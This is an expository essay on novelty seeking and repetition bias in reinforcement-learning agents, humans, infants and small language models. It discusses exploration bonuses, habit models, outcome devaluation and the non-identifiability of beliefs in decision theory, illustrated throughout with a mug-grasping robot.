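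The prediction error for the erratic grasp never falls, because practice can't make a random outcome predictable. An agent rewarded for prediction error can therefore get stuck on anything random. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after an imagined agent that forever watches a television that changes channels at random. The information gain from the grasp does fall, because the robot becomes sure that the grasp works half the time and has nothing more to learn about it.

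The count bonus is the same for both grasps because it doesn't depend on the results. If the robot's load cells were disconnected, its information gain about the grasp's success rate would be zero from the start, but the count bonus would still fall to 0.10 by the 101st attempt.

How an agent explores also depends on whether the bonus rewards new states or new actions. Gruaz and colleagues simulated agents in artificial mazes of 100 states. Their novelty bonus rewarded rarely visited states, while their information-gain bonus led agents to try unknown actions. In mazes where many actions led back to the same few states, novelty seekers discovered new states fastest, because the other agents kept testing actions that returned them to those states. In one set of mazes with many branches, novelty seekers were among the worst, because they passed by actions they had never tried.

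### A goal or a shortcut

An agent that could calculate the exact value of information would need no novelty bonus, but the calculation is laborious. In *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, Wittmann, Daw and colleagues (2008) describe the bonus as an engineer's shortcut that works because agents usually know little about new options, so rewarding newness leads them to explore roughly where they should.

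Valuing novelty works quite well as a shortcut. When Gruaz and colleagues gave agents an equal mixture of novelty and information gain, the agents came close to the best performance in 135 classes of maze, whether the aim was to discover states, learn an accurate map or visit all states evenly. They also did very well at collecting ordinary rewards. So evolution might plausibly have given animals a bonus of this kind, as an intrinsic motive that arose because it was useful, like Barto's evolved rewards.

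A preference for new options can also arise without any reward for newness. Many designers use optimistic initial values, so the agent starts with too high an estimate for every option it hasn't tried. If the mug robot's estimate for any untried grasp were 0.90, it would choose the handle over the rim, at 0.86, only because it expected the handle to work better. A few failures would correct the estimate. The agent's first choices look like those of an agent that values novelty for its own sake, but they come from a mistaken estimate.

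Unlike the value of information, which is zero at the last choice, a novelty bonus and an inflated estimate both persist to the end.

### What a bonus stands in for

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) gives a general account of what such bonuses do. Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. A learning agent doesn't know which process it is in. The Bayes-adaptive version handles this by including the agent's whole history of observations in its state. Each observation then moves the agent to a new state of knowledge, and an optimal agent plans a path through these states as it would plan a route through a maze.

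Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. It can eat there for a sure reward, or use energy to inspect a nearby bush. Butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best food in the area, but one time in ten something better is close by. If later rewards matter enough, the caterpillar should inspect the bush once. If the bush is no good, it should return to the weed and never leave again, so a caterpillar that explores optimally may still spend nearly all its life following a routine.

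Lidayan and colleagues split the value of being in physical state s with history h into two parts:

V(s, h) = V(s, h₀) + [V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)]

The first part, which they call the value of opportunity, is what the state would be worth to an agent with only its starting beliefs, h₀. The part in brackets is the value of the information gathered so far. Watching television may teach the agent a lot, but the value of that information is zero unless the agent can use it to get more reward. Searching an empty corner of a maze has value because it narrows down where the reward could be.

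In the two-mug problem, the information-gain bonus can be far from this value. What the robot learns from the first mug is worth 1/6 of a success if the new grasp works and nothing if it fails. The bonus is 0.193 in both cases, and it would still be 0.193 if there were no second mug.

On this account, bonuses for novelty, prediction error and information gain all encourage agents to collect information that ordinary learning methods undervalue. SMiRL's reward for familiar states corrects a different error by lowering the value of unpredictable states. This helps where unpredictability usually means danger, but leads to the dark-room problem where it doesn't. Both kinds of bonus only approximate what is worth doing, so both can fail.

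### When a bonus leaves the best behaviour unchanged

A bonus that is meant only to guide learning shouldn't change which behaviour is best. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues found a form of bonus that guarantees this when the bonus depends on physical states. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that intrinsic rewards often don't have this form and so may change the optimal policy. Lidayan and colleagues extended the form to bonuses that depend on the agent's history:

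F(hₜ) = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

Here γ is the discount on later rewards, and the potential φ is a number for how desirable a history is.

For example, let φ be the number of different grasps the robot has used, and let γ be 0.9. The robot has used only the rim grasp. If it keeps using the rim forever, the bonus is 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 at every step, which adds up to −1 after discounting. If it tries the handle now, it gets 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. After that, the bonus is 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 at every step, which adds up to −1.8 after discounting, so the total is also −1. The initial 0.8 can lead a robot whose estimates are still poor to try the handle, but a robot that plans correctly has no more reason to try it than it would without the bonus. An ordinary bonus of 0.8 for a new grasp, without the later deductions, could change the robot's best plan.

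Lidayan and colleagues prove that in meta-learning, where a system searches for the learning algorithm that does best across a family of tasks, a bonus is guaranteed to leave the best algorithm unchanged if and only if it has this form. They also prove a result for an ordinary agent that learns a policy for a single task, provided that the potential also has an upper limit and never falls during training. For any margin ε, after enough training, the policy that is best with the bonus earns within ε of the most that any policy could earn without it.

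They tested this with 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. An agent whose potential was the number of different levers it had tried explored more levers than an agent without a bonus, and still ended up pulling the right one every time. A bonus for variety in the last ten pulls worked badly, because the agent kept switching between the right lever and useless ones.

Another of their tests used a bonus for a familiar action. Agents had ten pulls on two levers, one that gave a reward 10% of the time and one that did so 90% of the time. The bonus depended on how often the agent had pulled whichever lever gave a reward first. Used as a potential, the bonus helped the meta-learner find the best strategy sooner. Used as a direct reward, it produced agents that stayed with the first lever to reward them, even if it was the 10% lever.

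These theorems are about designed agents and don't show which kind of bonus animals or people have. But they suggest that if novelty only guides learning in this way, it should stop affecting what people do once they have learned the task.

### Familiar pictures, unknown odds

In everyday life, people nearly always know little about a new option. To separate novelty from uncertainty, an experimenter can make people familiar with an option's appearance without telling them anything about its payoff.

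Wittmann and colleagues did this with 64 landscape photographs. Before the main task, people saw half of the photographs eight times each. They then made 300 choices among four photographs at a time, each with its own fixed chance of winning £1. After an average of about 20 trials, another photograph, either new or from the familiar set, replaced one of the four. The chances of winning came from the same range for both sets, so the new photographs were no better and no more uncertain than the familiar ones.

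The researchers fitted a learning model to the choices of 15 people. The fitted starting values were £0.41 for new photographs and £0.37 for familiar ones, so novelty was worth about 4 pence. In a model like this, the advantage shrinks each time the person chooses the photograph. For instance, if each result closed 20% of the gap between the estimate and the outcome, less than half a penny of the advantage would remain after ten choices.

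Wittmann and colleagues conclude that people use a picture's newness as a substitute for uncertainty about its payoff. That would make sense where new things are less well known, but in their experiment it was a small mistake. They compare it to falling for an old product in new packaging.

### Seeking novelty while avoiding uncertainty

Wittmann's design held uncertainty equal but didn't measure its effect. Cockburn, Man and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and uncertainty interact to regulate the balance between exploration and exploitation*, varied both novelty and uncertainty. In their preprint, 32 people visited 20 imaginary casinos and made about 20 choices in each, always between two slot machines that paid $1 or nothing. Every casino had three machines that players had seen before and two new ones. Players knew that each casino set its own odds, so when they arrived they didn't know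 the odds on any machine, even one they recognised.

When two machines had about the same expected payoff, players favoured a new machine over a familiar one, with a coefficient of 0.39. Between two familiar machines, they avoided the one with more estimation uncertainty (−0.26). If these coefficients are log-odds, players chose the new machine about 60% of the time and the more uncertain one about 44% of the time. In a second experiment with 79 people, both effects were smaller but in the same direction (0.23 and −0.16).

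The two effects also changed differently during a visit. At the start, when players could still use what they learned, estimation uncertainty had no effect on average. Later, as the chances to use new information ran out, players increasingly avoided this uncertainty. The value of information predicts a change in this direction, but it doesn't predict the change in novelty's effect. New machines became more attractive towards the end of a visit, when trying them was least useful.

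Cockburn and colleagues explain this by the declining appeal of familiar machines rather than a growing taste for novelty. In their model, new machines start with an inflated estimate, and uncertainty affects only the scores of familiar ones. Suppose that two untried machines, one new and one familiar, would otherwise both have an estimate of 0.50. The new one starts at 0.55 and stays there until the player tries it. The familiar one gets 0.05 added for uncertainty early in the visit and 0.15 subtracted near the end, so its score falls from 0.55 to 0.35, which puts the new machine ahead. Among the models they compared, this one had a 96% probability of being the most common among players.

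If the model is right, the players expected new machines to pay more, rather than valuing novelty for its own sake. Choices alone can hardly distinguish these explanations. When the researchers simulated players with either an inflated estimate of new machines' payouts or a separate novelty bonus, their analysis identified the right mechanism only 54% of the time. In brain scans, inflated estimates explained activity better in most of the tissue where one explanation fit better than the other. This evidence is indirect and depends on the model being a good description of what the brain computes.

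*Novelty is not surprise* reports a different result from another kind of task, in which people had to find their way to a goal through a series of images. A model based on seeking rarely visited states explained their exploration better than models based on optimistic initial values or on seeking surprise or uncertainty. However, Gruaz and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the task's layout, which resembled their mazes without branches, where seeking novelty works especially well.

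### Children, adolescents and adults

In *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development*, Nussenbaum, Martin and colleagues (2023) adapted the casino task for 122 people aged 8 to 27. Players looked for coins that cartoon creatures had hidden. In each of the ten rounds, they had a different creature and chose 15 times among three hiding places. After the first round, one of the three places in each round was new. The chance of finding a coin was 20% or 30% in the worst place, 50% in the middle one and 70% or 80% in the best.

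Expected payoff had by far the strongest effect on choices, with an odds ratio of 3.22, compared with 1.34 for novelty and 0.89 for uncertainty. A ratio above 1 means that the feature attracted players, and a ratio below 1 means that it put them off. The table shows how often each age group chose the newer or the more uncertain hiding place when the expected payoffs were nearly equal.

| Option chosen | Children | Adolescents | Adults |
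|---|---|---|---|
| The newer one | 59.1% | 59.1% | 58.3% |
| The more uncertain one | 52.7% | 48.9% | 41.9% |

Attraction to novelty was about the same at every age, while avoidance of uncertainty increased with age. Children may explore more than adults because uncertainty deters them less, not because they like new things more. Children did notice uncertainty, since they took longer to respond when they chose a more uncertain place.

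### Exploring with nothing to gain

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a noisy TV into a task for people. Each of 57 participants moved through a network of 61 images by pressing one of three disks under each image. Three of the images were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and participants had to reach a goal five times. One action led into a group of 50 images that contained no goals and where most moves were random.

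Nearly everyone could reach only one of the goals in practice, and its value varied between participants. Those who had found the 2-franc goal had good reason to keep searching, and they did not cut back on visiting the random images over the remaining rounds. Those who had found the 4-franc goal knew that nothing better existed, but some of them still explored the random images. Getting lost doesn't explain this well, since 30 of the 57 participants could later draw the whole path to the goal.

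An agent that seeks information gain would lose interest in the random images once it had learned that the moves were random. A novelty seeker would stay interested much longer, because a hundred visits spread over 50 images amount to only about two each. Simulated novelty-seeking agents fitted to the participants' behaviour reproduced its main features. This is better evidence for an intrinsic novelty motive than the casino task offers, at least for the participants who had already found the top prize.

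*Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* (Dubois, Habicht and colleagues, 2021) might seem to contradict these results, but its experiment can't separate the effects of novelty and uncertainty. Participants picked apples from three trees. They chose an unsampled tree more often when they had six picks than when they had one, as they might if they valued the information it would give them, but that tree also had the most uncertain payoff.

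### New pictures are not new procedures

On average, people in all of these experiments favoured newer photographs, machines and hiding places over those they had seen before, even when the newer option offered no better odds. A general preference for the familiar would have produced the opposite result. Mere exposure may still have made the old pictures more likeable, but if so, the effect was too weak to decide what people chose.

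We can learn much less about routines from these results, because only the pictures were new. A player who tries a new slot machine presses the same button as before and can't do it badly. For the mug robot, the nearest equivalent is using its practised rim grasp on a mug of a new colour. The handle grasp is a new action, which might need practice or fail in an unexpected way, and none of these tasks offered a choice between a practised action and a new one.

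People also had little to lose, because the worst result of a choice was winning nothing. Wittmann and colleagues paid out only a fifth of the winnings, so the 4 pence that people gave up for novelty cost them less than a penny. Wittmann and colleagues also point out that rats avoid new foods, which could poison them, and that electric shocks can make animals avoid novelty in general. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts describe avoiding the unknown as a response to possible danger. Someone could easily be attracted to new pictures in a safe game and still strongly prefer known procedures when mistakes do serious harm.

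### Differences between people

People also differ widely in how much they value novelty. In Wittmann and colleagues' experiment, the average participant gave new photographs a starting value 12% higher than that of familiar ones, but individuals ranged from 53% higher to 17% lower, so at least one person preferred the familiar photographs. People who scored higher on a novelty-seeking questionnaire showed a stronger response to novelty in part of the brain's reward system.

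Attitudes to uncertainty vary at least as much. At the start of a casino visit, about half the players in Cockburn and colleagues' experiment sought uncertain machines and about half avoided them. The average effect was close to zero, but leaving uncertainty out of the model made its predictions clearly worse. Someone who saw only the average could conclude that people ignore uncertainty, when most of them respond to it.

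These differences seem fairly stable. When the same people do such a task on different days, their attitudes to uncertainty correlate at about 0.5. More anxious people tend to avoid uncertain options more, although the evidence is mixed. General intelligence may matter too. In Dubois and colleagues' task, people with higher IQ scores adjusted their exploration of the unsampled tree more according to how many picks they had left.

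### Berlyne's middle level

In *Aesthetics and Psychobiology* (1971), the psychologist Daniel Berlyne argued that how much we like something depends on how strongly it arouses us, and that novel, complex and surprising things arouse us more. Liking rises with arousal up to a point and then falls, so people prefer a moderate level. On this view, the same motive leads people to look for something new when their surroundings are too predictable and to return to what they know when they face too much novelty.

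If liking were highest at a novelty of 0.30, as measured by the count bonus in the earlier table, a new picture would become more attractive until about the eleventh viewing and less attractive after that. Montoya and colleagues found this general shape in their analysis of how liking changes with repeated exposure. There is similar evidence about predictability. In 2012, Celeste Kidd and colleagues found that infants were most likely to look away from events that were very predictable or very surprising. In 2019, Benjamin Gold and colleagues reported that listeners preferred music of medium predictability.

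The choice experiments give the idea less support, but they weren't designed to test it. Wittmann et al. compared only two levels of familiarity, zero and eight viewings, which is too few to detect a peak in the middle. Cockburn et al. and Nussenbaum et al. used a measure of novelty that falls with every viewing, from 0.083 for a picture never seen before to 0.038 after two viewings and 0.006 after ten. Their regressions tested whether people chose options more or less often as novelty increased, but not whether choices peaked at an intermediate level. Since people favoured the newer options overall, any peak in these tasks was probably near the new end of the scale.

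A supporter of Berlyne could reply that another slot machine is only mildly new to someone who has already seen dozens, so the new machines might be at the middle level of novelty, below something truly strange. This could be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute. If researchers decide where the middle is only after seeing what people choose, they can count a preference for either the new or the familiar as confirmation.

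Learning could also produce a preference for moderate novelty without a built-in ideal level. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* lists learning progress among the proposed drives of curiosity. An agent rewarded for how quickly its predictions improve gains nothing from a white wall, which it already predicts perfectly, or from a noisy television, which it will never predict. It will prefer things it is still getting better at predicting. It would stay with a routine while practice improved its predictions, then look for something else once they stopped improving, even if the routine worked well.

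## Repeating an action without preferring it

An agent may repeat an action because it has done it before, even if it doesn't expect the action to succeed more often, have clearer odds or be more pleasant than the alternatives. In 1911, the psychologist Edward Thorndike distinguished this kind of repetition from learning through reward. Under his law of effect, an action becomes more likely if it leads to a reward. Under his law of exercise, an action becomes more likely each time the agent performs it, whatever the result. If a grasp works in 18 of 20 attempts, it becomes more likely under both laws, so we can learn little from a successful routine about which law produced it.

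### A habit that ignores its results

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, turned the law of exercise into a computational model. Most earlier models treated a habit as a stored value. In those models, the agent keeps a running estimate of each action's reward and picks the action with the highest estimate, without checking what it currently wants. In Miller and colleagues' model, habits develop because taking an action directly strengthens the tendency to repeat it.

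*A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* uses the same learning rule. If the maximum strength is 1, each use of an action changes its habit strength from H to

H + α × (1 − H)

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The rule has no term for reward.

Suppose α is 0.1 and the mug robot's rim grasp starts with a strength of zero. The strength is 0.10 after one use, 0.19 after two and 0.27 after three. Each use closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1, so growth slows. The strength reaches 0.65 after ten uses and 0.88 after twenty. These figures would be the same if the grasp had worked in only two of the twenty attempts instead of 18.

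Suppose the rim grasp stops working. After ten failures, a stored value of 0.86 with the same learning rate falls to 0.30, while the habit strength rises from 0.88 to 0.96.

How much this matters depends on how the agent combines habits with goals. Miller and colleagues' model has an arbiter, a component that sets the weight of each. Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, use a simpler scheme, in which the probability of choosing an action is proportional to

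exp(β × (estimated value + habit strength))

where β measures how consistently the agent picks the action with the higher total. In their version, the strengths of the actions that the agent passes over also shrink.

Suppose β is 5 and the robot correctly believes that the handle grasp works 95% of the time and the rim grasp 86%. Without a habit, it would use the rim on 39% of mugs. With a habit strength of 0.88 for the rim and zero for the handle, it would use the rim on 98%. The habit wears off fairly quickly. If an operator made the robot use the handle six times in a row, the handle's habit strength would be slightly higher than the rim's.

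### Outcome devaluation

The standard test for habit is outcome devaluation. In a typical experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill or pairing the food with illness. When the rat gets the lever back, pressing it no longer delivers food, so the rat can't learn during the test that the food has become worse. If it presses less than a rat whose food kept its value, its pressing depended on wanting the food. If it presses just as much, researchers call the pressing a habit. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes studies in which animals with extensive training persisted in this way.

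Devaluation can show that an agent isn't acting on its current goal, but it doesn't distinguish the law of exercise from the law of effect. Suppose an operator tells the mug robot that nobody needs mugs any more. A robot that plans from its current goal stops at once. A robot with a stored value of 0.86 for the rim grasp keeps going until new results lower that value, and a robot with a habit strength of 0.88 also keeps going.

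The devaluation test can also make an ordinary choice look like a habit. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, reviewed experiments in which a cue associated with an outcome prompts people or animals to perform the action that used to earn it. Weak devaluation, such as eating one kind of food to fullness, didn't affect these responses, but strong and complete devaluation disrupted them substantially. So someone who appears to act from habit may still want the outcome a little. *The evaluation of devaluation* recommends measuring how much value the outcome lost for each participant and making sure that participants have no other reason to respond.

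Another approach is to vary how often people do something separately from how much it is rewarded. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) did this in two tasks and found that responses people had made more often in training became stronger habits at test. These habits showed little relation to the usual value-based measures, as we would expect if the two laws describe different processes.

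### Separating repetition from reward

Wagner and colleagues looked for the same effect in 15 datasets, nine from new tasks with 351 people and six from published experiments with 350. In the new tasks, people first learned about separate groups of pictures. In one task, picture A won money 70% of the time and its partner B 50%, while C won 70% of the time and its partner D 20%. After a three-minute break, people had to choose between A and C for the first time.

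Across three similar versions of this task, 73% of 94 people chose picture C over another that was equally good. Earlier researchers had explained such results by proposing that people learn how good a picture is relative to its partner, and C beat its partner, D, by more than the other picture beat its own. But people had also chosen C more often during learning, because D was so clearly worse.

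To separate these explanations, Wagner and colleagues ran a task in which the A–B pair appeared 50 times and the C–D pair 30 times. C still had a larger advantage over D than A had over B, but people now chose A more often than C during learning. When they later chose between A and C, 71% of 49 people picked A, so relative value can't be the whole explanation.

However, this result doesn't completely isolate the effect of repetition. People had also seen picture A and its results more often, so they might have preferred it because it was familiar or because it had less estimation uncertainty. They had won more money from it in total, too. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's case-based rule with an aspiration level of 0.5, 50 choices of A would score 50 × 0.2 = 10 and 30 choices of C would score 6, so an agent that adds up its past results would pick A even without a repetition bias.

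Two other tasks avoid most of these problems because both pairs of pictures appeared 30 times. A won 60% of the time and its partner 40%, while C won 76% of the time and its partner 56%. In one task, the researchers made C lose and its partner win on some early trials, so people chose C less often during learning. Afterwards, only half of 30 people preferred C to A, although C won more often. In the other task, which had no such trials, 83% of 29 people preferred C. People had seen A and C equally often, so exposure alone doesn't explain the difference. But the early losses may have given people a lasting low opinion of C, which would be an effect of reward.

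The overall pattern also supports a repetition bias. Across 25 pairs of options with equal payoffs, how often people chose an option during learning correlated with how often they preferred it later (0.62, plausible range 0.32 to 0.82). A model that added a repetition bias to ordinary reward learning fitted best in 12 of the 15 data sets and second best in the other three. Results for individuals were more mixed. In the three versions of the first task, the repetition model fitted 43% of people best, and the relative-value model fitted 44% best.

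In two of the published experiments, the researchers sometimes blocked the best option, so people had to take the second best. Wagner and colleagues' model fitted much better when these forced choices did not add to the repetition bias. This result fits poorly with Thorndike's law of exercise, which implies that repeating any action, even a forced one, should strengthen it. Deciding on an action may therefore strengthen it more than carrying it out.

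In all these tasks, people chose a picture with a click. Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, studied something closer to a routine. Seventy people had six seconds to make four moves across a grid, trying to collect a target number of points. The researchers highlighted a default sequence of moves, which people used in 54% of the trials, though it offered the highest expected reward in 44%.

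If repetition builds up a bias, people should use the default more as the experiment goes on. Legler and colleagues report in their preprint that its use rose only from 53.3% of trials in the first half to 55.2% in the second, which could easily be chance. Its use also showed no clear rise in trials where another sequence was better. People became more likely to start with the default's first move and used slightly fewer different sequences, but they may have been learning which sequences gave poor rewards. The main evidence for a repetition bias in this task comes from computational models, which fit the choices best when they combined reward seeking with repetition. This evidence is weaker than a visible change in behaviour because it depends on the models describing reward seeking correctly.

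### What the ratings mean

In most of their new tasks, Wagner and colleagues also asked people to rate the options at the end. When two options had equal payoffs, people tended to give a higher rating to the one they had chosen more often. The correlation was 0.43, so differences in choice frequency accounted for about 18% of the variation in rating differences. This resembles the psychologist Jack Brehm's theory that people value an option more after choosing it. An agent could then start repeating an action without preferring it and come to prefer it.

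But people were rating how well each option paid, not how much they liked it. If repetition raised the ratings, it changed people's beliefs, and their next choice could have an ordinary instrumental explanation. This would be like the mug robot adding imaginary successes to the rim grasp's count each time it used that grasp. The robot would then choose the rim because it expected the rim to work better, though part of that expectation came from repetition rather than results.

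The influence could also run the other way, since someone who already thought that A paid better would choose it more often. Wagner and colleagues report that the values estimated by their learning model did not differ between the two options at the end of learning. This is some evidence that reward did not produce the difference in ratings. However, the model assumes that people learn from rewards without bias, so this result can't rule out biased learning.

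Critics of Brehm's theory have argued that people may prefer what they chose because they are more certain about it. In the tasks where options either won or lost, people agreed more closely about the payoffs of options they had chosen often, which Wagner and colleagues take as a sign of greater certainty. To test whether repetition itself creates a liking, an experimenter could randomly pick which of two equal options each person has to repeat, show everyone the same results for both, and ask about liking and expected payoff separately. Forced choices seem to have less effect, so the experimenter might have to steer people towards an option instead, for example by pairing it with a much worse one.

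### Familiarity first, novelty later

Young infants tend to keep looking at things they have already seen, while older ones turn to new things sooner. Perone and Spencer (2013), in *Autonomous visual exploration creates developmental change in familiarity and novelty seeking behaviors*, produced the same shift in a simulated infant that has no motive to seek either familiarity or novelty, so the shift can occur without a change in preference.

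The simulated infant looks at objects of different colours. Looking at an object excites a layer of model neurons for perception, which keeps the infant's gaze on the object. The activity also spreads to another layer, for working memory. When the memory of the object is strong enough, it suppresses the perceptual activity for that colour, and the infant becomes more likely to look elsewhere.

The simulated infant's perception and memory layers both keep lasting traces of what they have processed. Traces in the perception layer help the infant take in a familiar colour and keep looking at it, while traces in the memory layer make memories form faster, so it looks away sooner. At first, memories form slowly and the infant lingers on familiar objects. With experience, they form quickly, so it soon leaves familiar objects and spends more time on new ones.

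Perone and Spencer tested the simulation with a task from research on real infants. Each trial shows a picture that never changes beside a new one. Researchers count the trials until the infant spends more than 55% of its looking time on the new picture for three trials in a row. As the simulated infant's experience grew to match ages 5, 7 and 12 months, it needed fewer trials, as real infants do. When Perone and Spencer weakened the connections between its neurons by 20% to represent preterm birth, it needed more trials, as real preterm infants do.

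More looking did not always lead to more novelty-seeking. The researchers gave some of the weaker simulations extra help to keep their gaze on each object. With this help, they matched the full-term simulation on average by 12 months, but some developed such strong perceptual traces that they went back to lingering on familiar objects.

Perone and Spencer adjusted the starting settings by hand until the results resembled the infant data, so the close match with real infants is less impressive than it looks. A critic could also argue that the connection through which memory suppresses perception is a built-in novelty motive. But the simulation has no objective that scores objects for being new or familiar, so it lacks the kind of intrinsic motive that SMiRL or a novelty-seeking agent has. It shows that the shift can happen without such a motive, although real infants may still have one.

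### Copying the commonest action

Language models can repeat an action because it appears often in the text they are given. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each model read a record of earlier button presses and their results, then chose among ten buttons with different average rewards. The researchers created the records by pressing buttons at random and then repeating the last press up to 100 times. The repeated button was therefore much more common in the record, though it had only a one in ten chance of being the best.

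The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most common button 96% of the time, and its certainty increased with the number of repetitions. The 27-billion-parameter model chose that button only 14% of the time, close to the 10% expected from random choice. Schmied and colleagues call the small model's behaviour frequency bias. They suggest that it comes from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict existing text, because controllers trained to imitate recorded behaviour show similar copying.

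The mechanism here differs from the law of exercise, although the behavior looks similar. The small model hadn't made the button presses in the record, and its parameters didn't change during the test, so practice couldn't have strengthened anything. If the researchers removed the repeated presses from its input, the bias towards that button should disappear immediately, whereas a habit would persist without a record of how it formed.

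The 27-billion model had a different problem. It settled too early on the best button it had tried so far, which Schmied and colleagues call greediness. When the models chose which buttons to press, the 27-billion model had tried only 65% of the ten buttons after 50 steps, and the 2-billion model only 40%. Both may seem attached to a routine. But if the favoured button began to give poor rewards, the greedy model should switch to another, while a model with a strong frequency bias should keep pressing it.

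Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and its small and large versions behaved very differently, so newer and bigger models may not share the small model's bias. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) also found greediness in language models trained on bandit problems. They settled on an option sooner than the same models did before training, and within a single run they tended to choose the best option either almost always or hardly ever. These results concern early commitment to an option that has given high rewards, so they don't settle whether newer models also copy the most common action when its rewards are low.

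### Repetition as a way to save memory

Repeating an action regardless of its reward might be a sensible way to save memory. Gershman (2020), in *Origin of perseveration in the trade-off between reward and complexity*, argues that perseveration, another name for repetition bias, helps an agent use a simpler policy. An agent that does the same thing in every situation has almost nothing to remember, while one that acts differently in each has to remember which action goes with which situation. Saving memory is separate from saving planning effort, because a policy can be hard to work out but easy to remember.

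Gershman measures a policy's complexity by how much the situation tells an observer about which action the agent will take. An agent that wants as much reward as possible for a given complexity should choose action a in situation s with a probability proportional to

P(a) × exp(β × Q(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the expected reward, P(a) is how often the agent takes the action across all situations, and β is higher when the agent can afford a more complex policy. The factor P(a) favours actions that the agent takes often, much like the law of exercise, but here it follows from the aim of saving memory.

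Suppose that 80% of mugs suit the rim grasp and 20% suit the handle, and that the right grasp always works and the wrong one always fails. The table compares four policies.

| Policy | Mugs lifted | Rim used on handle mugs | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always match the grasp to the mug | 100% | 0% | 0.72 bits |
| Make a mistake on one mug in ten, whichever kind it is | 90% | 10% | 0.36 bits |
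| Follow Gershman's formula with β = 2.2 | 90% | 44% | 0.25 bits |
| Always use the rim | 80% | 100% | 0 bits |

A robot that follows the formula lifts as many mugs as the robot that errs equally on both kinds, but its policy is about 30% less complex because it makes most of its mistakes on the rarer kind, the mugs that suit the handle. It uses the rim on nearly half of those mugs, which looks like a bad habit.

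Gershman tested the formula on data from 91 people who learned which action to take for each picture, and from 1,000 players of an online game. If people follow the formula exactly, the logarithm of P(a) should have a weight of 1 in their choices. The estimated weight was between 0.5 and 1.5 for 89% of the learners and 96% of the players. However, people with the simplest policies earned less than they could have at the same complexity, so their repetition wasn't an efficient way to save memory.

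Repetition can also help for other reasons. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* reports simulations based on how mice behaved in a reward-learning task. The mice perseverated by about the amount that would get them the most reward, but only because they learned poorly from rewards. Simulated mice that learned better got more reward and did not benefit from perseverating. *Opposite effects of choice history and evidence history resolve a paradox* notes that repeating a judgement is harmful in most laboratory tasks, where each trial is independent of the last, but probably useful in everyday surroundings, which usually stay stable for a while.

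Gershman's account and the law of exercise can both be true. Animals might have a simple habit mechanism because it usually saves memory. An experimenter can still test whether repetition depends on how much memory it saves. If it does, people should repeat actions more when they have more situations to tell apart, and less when they have a written reminder of what to do in each. Wagner and colleagues found that adding a repetition bias improved their model more in complex tasks than in simple ones, although they hadn't designed the tasks to test this.

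A task with only one situation would separate the two accounts more sharply. Every policy then has zero complexity, so repeating an inferior action can't make the policy simpler, and Gershman's formula predicts that the agent will always choose the best action. The law of exercise still predicts a bias toward the repeated action. Suppose a robot handles only one kind of mug and has used the rim grasp 100 times. If it has learned that the handle works better and still reaches for the rim, it isn't doing so to keep its policy simple.

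An agent that repeats an action without preferring it might be avoiding the effort of making a decision. *Perseveration on cognitive strategies* (Weis and Kunde, 2023) lists this as one possible reason why people stick with one way of solving a problem even when another works equally well. To rule it out, an experimenter could make repeating an action take as much effort as switching, for example by requiring people to compare both options and confirm their choice on every trial.

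## How tests can tell these explanations apart

Two agents can make the same choices for different reasons. Agent A believes that its routine succeeds with probability 0.9 and the alternative with probability 0.6. Agent B believes that both succeed with probability 0.75, but its objective adds 0.3 for any well-practised action. If a success is worth 1, A scores the routine at 0.9 and the alternative at 0.6, while B scores them at 1.05 and 0.75.

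Both agents prefer the routine by 0.3, so both choose it. Measuring how strongly they prefer it doesn't tell the agents apart either, because if an experimenter offers a bonus for using the alternative, each agent switches when the bonus exceeds 0.3.

Increasing the value of a success distinguishes A from B. If a success is worth 10, A scores the two procedures at 9 and 6, and B scores them at 7.8 and 7.5. A's margin has grown to 3, while B's is still 0.3. A bonus of 1 for the alternative now makes B switch but not A.

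This test assumes that the familiarity term doesn't grow with the stakes. Agent C also gives both procedures a 0.75 probability of success, but it values a success 40% more if a well-practised action produced it. It scores the routine at 0.75 × 1.4 = 1.05 when a success is worth 1, and at 10.5 when a success is worth 10. Its margins are 0.3 and 3, the same as A's.

The test also assumes that agents take the stakes into account. An agent that has A's beliefs but always treats a success as worth 1 would switch for a bonus of 1 at either level, as B does.

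### What bets leave open

Agent C is an example of a known problem in decision theory. Savage showed that if an agent's preferences satisfy his postulates, we can represent them with a probability for each state of the world and a utility for each consequence. We usually call these probabilities the agent's beliefs. But Karni (2008) points out in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* that they are unique only if we assume that a consequence has the same utility in every state, which the postulates don't imply.

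Karni's proof is short. Take the probabilities π(s) and utilities u that fit the agent's choices, and any bounded function γ(s) that is positive in every state. Then define

new utility in state s = u / γ(s)

new probability of state s = π(s) × γ(s) / E(γ)

where E(γ) is the average of γ under the original probabilities. When we multiply the new probability by the new utility, γ(s) cancels. Every option's expected utility is then divided by the same number, E(γ), so the ranking of the options stays the same. Because there are infinitely many such functions, infinitely many sets of beliefs fit the same choices.

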